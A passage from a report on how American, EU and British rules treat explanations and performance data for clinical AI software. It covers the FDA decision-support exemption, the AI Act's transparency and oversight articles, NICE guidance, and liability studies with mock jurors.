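A program like Watson for Oncology could pass the first three conditions. Its inputs were facts someone had typed in from the notes, and the FDA accepts a prioritised list of treatments as a recommendation. The guidance would allow the program to use a specific mutation result from an authorised test, but not to analyse a file of the patient's genetic variants.

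The fourth condition is much harder for such a program to meet. The guidance gives an example of acceptable software that ranks chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. The software gives the doctor the full reports of the studies it relied on and describes how the developer selected them. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient, gives the basis for the ranking, and shows the warnings from each drug's label. In a parallel example about depression, the software fails because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies.

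Watson as IBM sold it would probably have failed this condition too, because its ranking was not based on the articles it displayed. To describe the basis honestly, IBM would have had to say that specialists trained Watson using patients they had invented. A developer could meet the condition with a ranking based on expert opinion, because the guidance lists an expert panel as a possible method. The developer would have to tell users that it used this method and how well the advice had performed in studies.

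The FDA's example of a mammography adviser shows how demanding the condition can be. The program analyzes the radiologist's report, not the image, and suggests follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and reports a summary of its performance. It still fails the condition, partly because the doctor can't tell whether the test cases were independent of the training cases or how they were distributed by breast density and ethnicity. She also can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation, so the FDA is in effect requiring a local explanation.

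The exemption's weakness is that developers judge for themselves whether their software qualifies. If it does, the FDA doesn't review it before doctors use it, so nobody at the agency checks the studies the developer describes. The exemption therefore lets a good explanation replace an official check on performance. This puts a lot of trust in explanations. Image explanations did little to correct biased predictions in the experiment with 457 clinicians, though a drug list with its studies attached is easier to check.

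### What the public can learn about an authorised device

Software that stays under FDA regulation must come with directions for use, but no general rule requires it to explain each output. In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator published joint principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. These voluntary principles call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", a qualification that allows for black-box models.

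Clinicians can look for test results in the public summary that accompanies an FDA authorisation, but it often omits the information they most want. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered the summaries of 692 devices. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. Fewer than half gave detailed results of performance studies. An earlier audit of 130 devices by Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford found that 126 had been tested only retrospectively, on existing data.

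The FDA may have seen more than the summaries contain, so the gaps don't prove that the devices were poorly tested. But a hospital can't use data that only the regulator has seen to judge whether a device suits its patients. Europe publishes even less. Its device law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and the highest-risk class of devices, which leaves out most software that reads scans.

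### What the AI Act will require

The European Union already requires medical devices to come with instructions that cover their purpose, performance and risks. The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include any AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment, so outlining tools, retinal classifiers and software that recommends cancer treatment would normally count as high-risk.

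Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This most naturally means that a developer must document an explanation feature if the product has one, not that every product must have one. A black-box model with thorough test results and clear instructions could probably comply.

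Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is sensible, but warning people about the bias does little to prevent it. The radiologists in the mammography experiments presumably knew that software makes mistakes, and many still followed its wrong advice.

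Article 86 does give a person significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right applies only to systems on a separate list in the Act, Annex III, which covers uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. The list includes software that sorts patients in emergency care and software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare. Software that reads mammograms, outlines organs or advises on cancer treatment isn't on the list as such. So if software wrongly scored a woman's mammogram as low-risk, she would normally have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

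### A later date and some unfinished rules

The high-risk requirements for medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by a year and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated since the Omnibus, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

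Lawmakers considered moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most of its requirements don't apply directly, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The final text moved only machinery, so medical devices must comply with both the Act and device law.

How much of Articles 13 and 14 will apply is still uncertain. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit the AI Act's overlapping requirements, including those two articles, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only given itself more time. That is a fair description for medical devices, at least until the Commission decides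 what to limit.

A developer that lawfully sells at least one unit of a product model before 2 August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. What counts as a significant change is unclear for software that developers update often. Some of Vara's updates during PRAIM changed its AI models, and a developer could reasonably argue that a retrained AI model has the same design.

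Hospitals already have one duty under the Act, which is to help staff learn about the AI they use. The Omnibus softened this duty, so hospitals no longer have to ensure that staff reach any particular level of knowledge.

### The British position

The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software under device regulations from 2002, which require evidence of safety and performance but contain no general duty to explain an output. In its 2022 plan for reforming software regulation, the agency acknowledged that the rules didn't adequately address whether people could interpret AI, and it included a project on the problem, called Glass Box. The transparency principles it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2024 are advisory.

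NICE, which advises the health service but doesn't license devices, has been more willing to recommend outlining software than software that reads chest X-rays. Its 2023 guidance on radiotherapy allowed hospitals to use nine outlining products while they collected more evidence, provided a health professional reviewed every outline. In the same month, it said software for finding suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays from GP referrals needed more research before routine use. Centres that already had the software could continue using it only as part of an evaluation and with a clinician reviewing the images.

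NICE treated the two kinds of software differently because an oncologist can correct a bad outline before treatment, whereas there was too little evidence of how X-ray software affected patients' diagnoses. Better explanations from the outlining software were not the reason. The trial by Woznitza and colleagues has since added some evidence on X-ray software, and found no clear gain in time to diagnosis. In January 2025 NICE also recommended four products that help clinicians find fractures on X-rays, again while hospitals gather evidence. In all these cases its main concern was the product's effect in use.

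### Facts about the tool and reasons for one output

The table separates the two kinds of duty. "Facts" means information that is the same for every patient.

| Rules | Facts about the tool | Reasons for a single output |
|---|---|---|
| American exemption for decision support | Purpose, inputs, development and test results | Needed in some form, but the details are only recommendations |
| American rules for authorised devices | Directions for use and usually a public summary | No general duty |
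| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (from August 2028) | Accuracy, limitations and how to oversee the system | Enough information to interpret the output, but probably no duty to give reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None | A right to an explanation, which leaves out most medical devices |
| British device regulations | Instructions, with evidence of safety and performance | No general duty |

The balance suits image-reading software reasonably well, because the facts in the middle column are the ones clinicians most need before they use it. But regulators don't make developers publish enough of those facts. Requiring every public summary to report accuracy by age, ethnic group and scanner would probably help hospitals more than requiring a heatmap with every scan.

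### Who is liable when the software is wrong

A clinician who follows bad advice from software can't usually defend herself just by blaming the software. In the United States and Britain, courts ask whether her care met the standard expected of a competent professional. She could fall short of it by accepting an obviously wrong output or by ignoring a correct one. NHS hospital trusts normally pay the compensation for their employees' negligence, but the clinician remains professionally responsible for her decision. Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI, so researchers have run studies with mock jurors.

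Tobia and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed after software recommended a drug dose. When the software recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, they did not show similar leniency if he had rejected it. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to follow the software when it agrees with usual practice, but less reason than one might expect to overrule it when it doesn't.

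Radiologists may face stronger pressure to agree with the software. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Nearly three-quarters sided with the patient if AI had detected the bleed, compared with about half if AI had missed it too. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

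In PRAIM, radiologists rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. If software records each rejection, a patient's lawyer could find the record years later, and a radiologist who knows this might call back women she would otherwise have reassured. Her best defence may be the software's error rate. Only about one in 11 of all alerts in PRAIM had led to a cancer diagnosis by the time of the report, so rejecting one was often reasonable. But these experiments used short written cases, and real jurors would hear from experts and discuss the evidence with each other.

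Patients can also sue the company that made the software. A new European product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult for the patient to prove. Developers therefore have good reason to keep records of software versions, inputs and outputs. These records could also help a clinician show that she acted sensibly on the information she had at the time.
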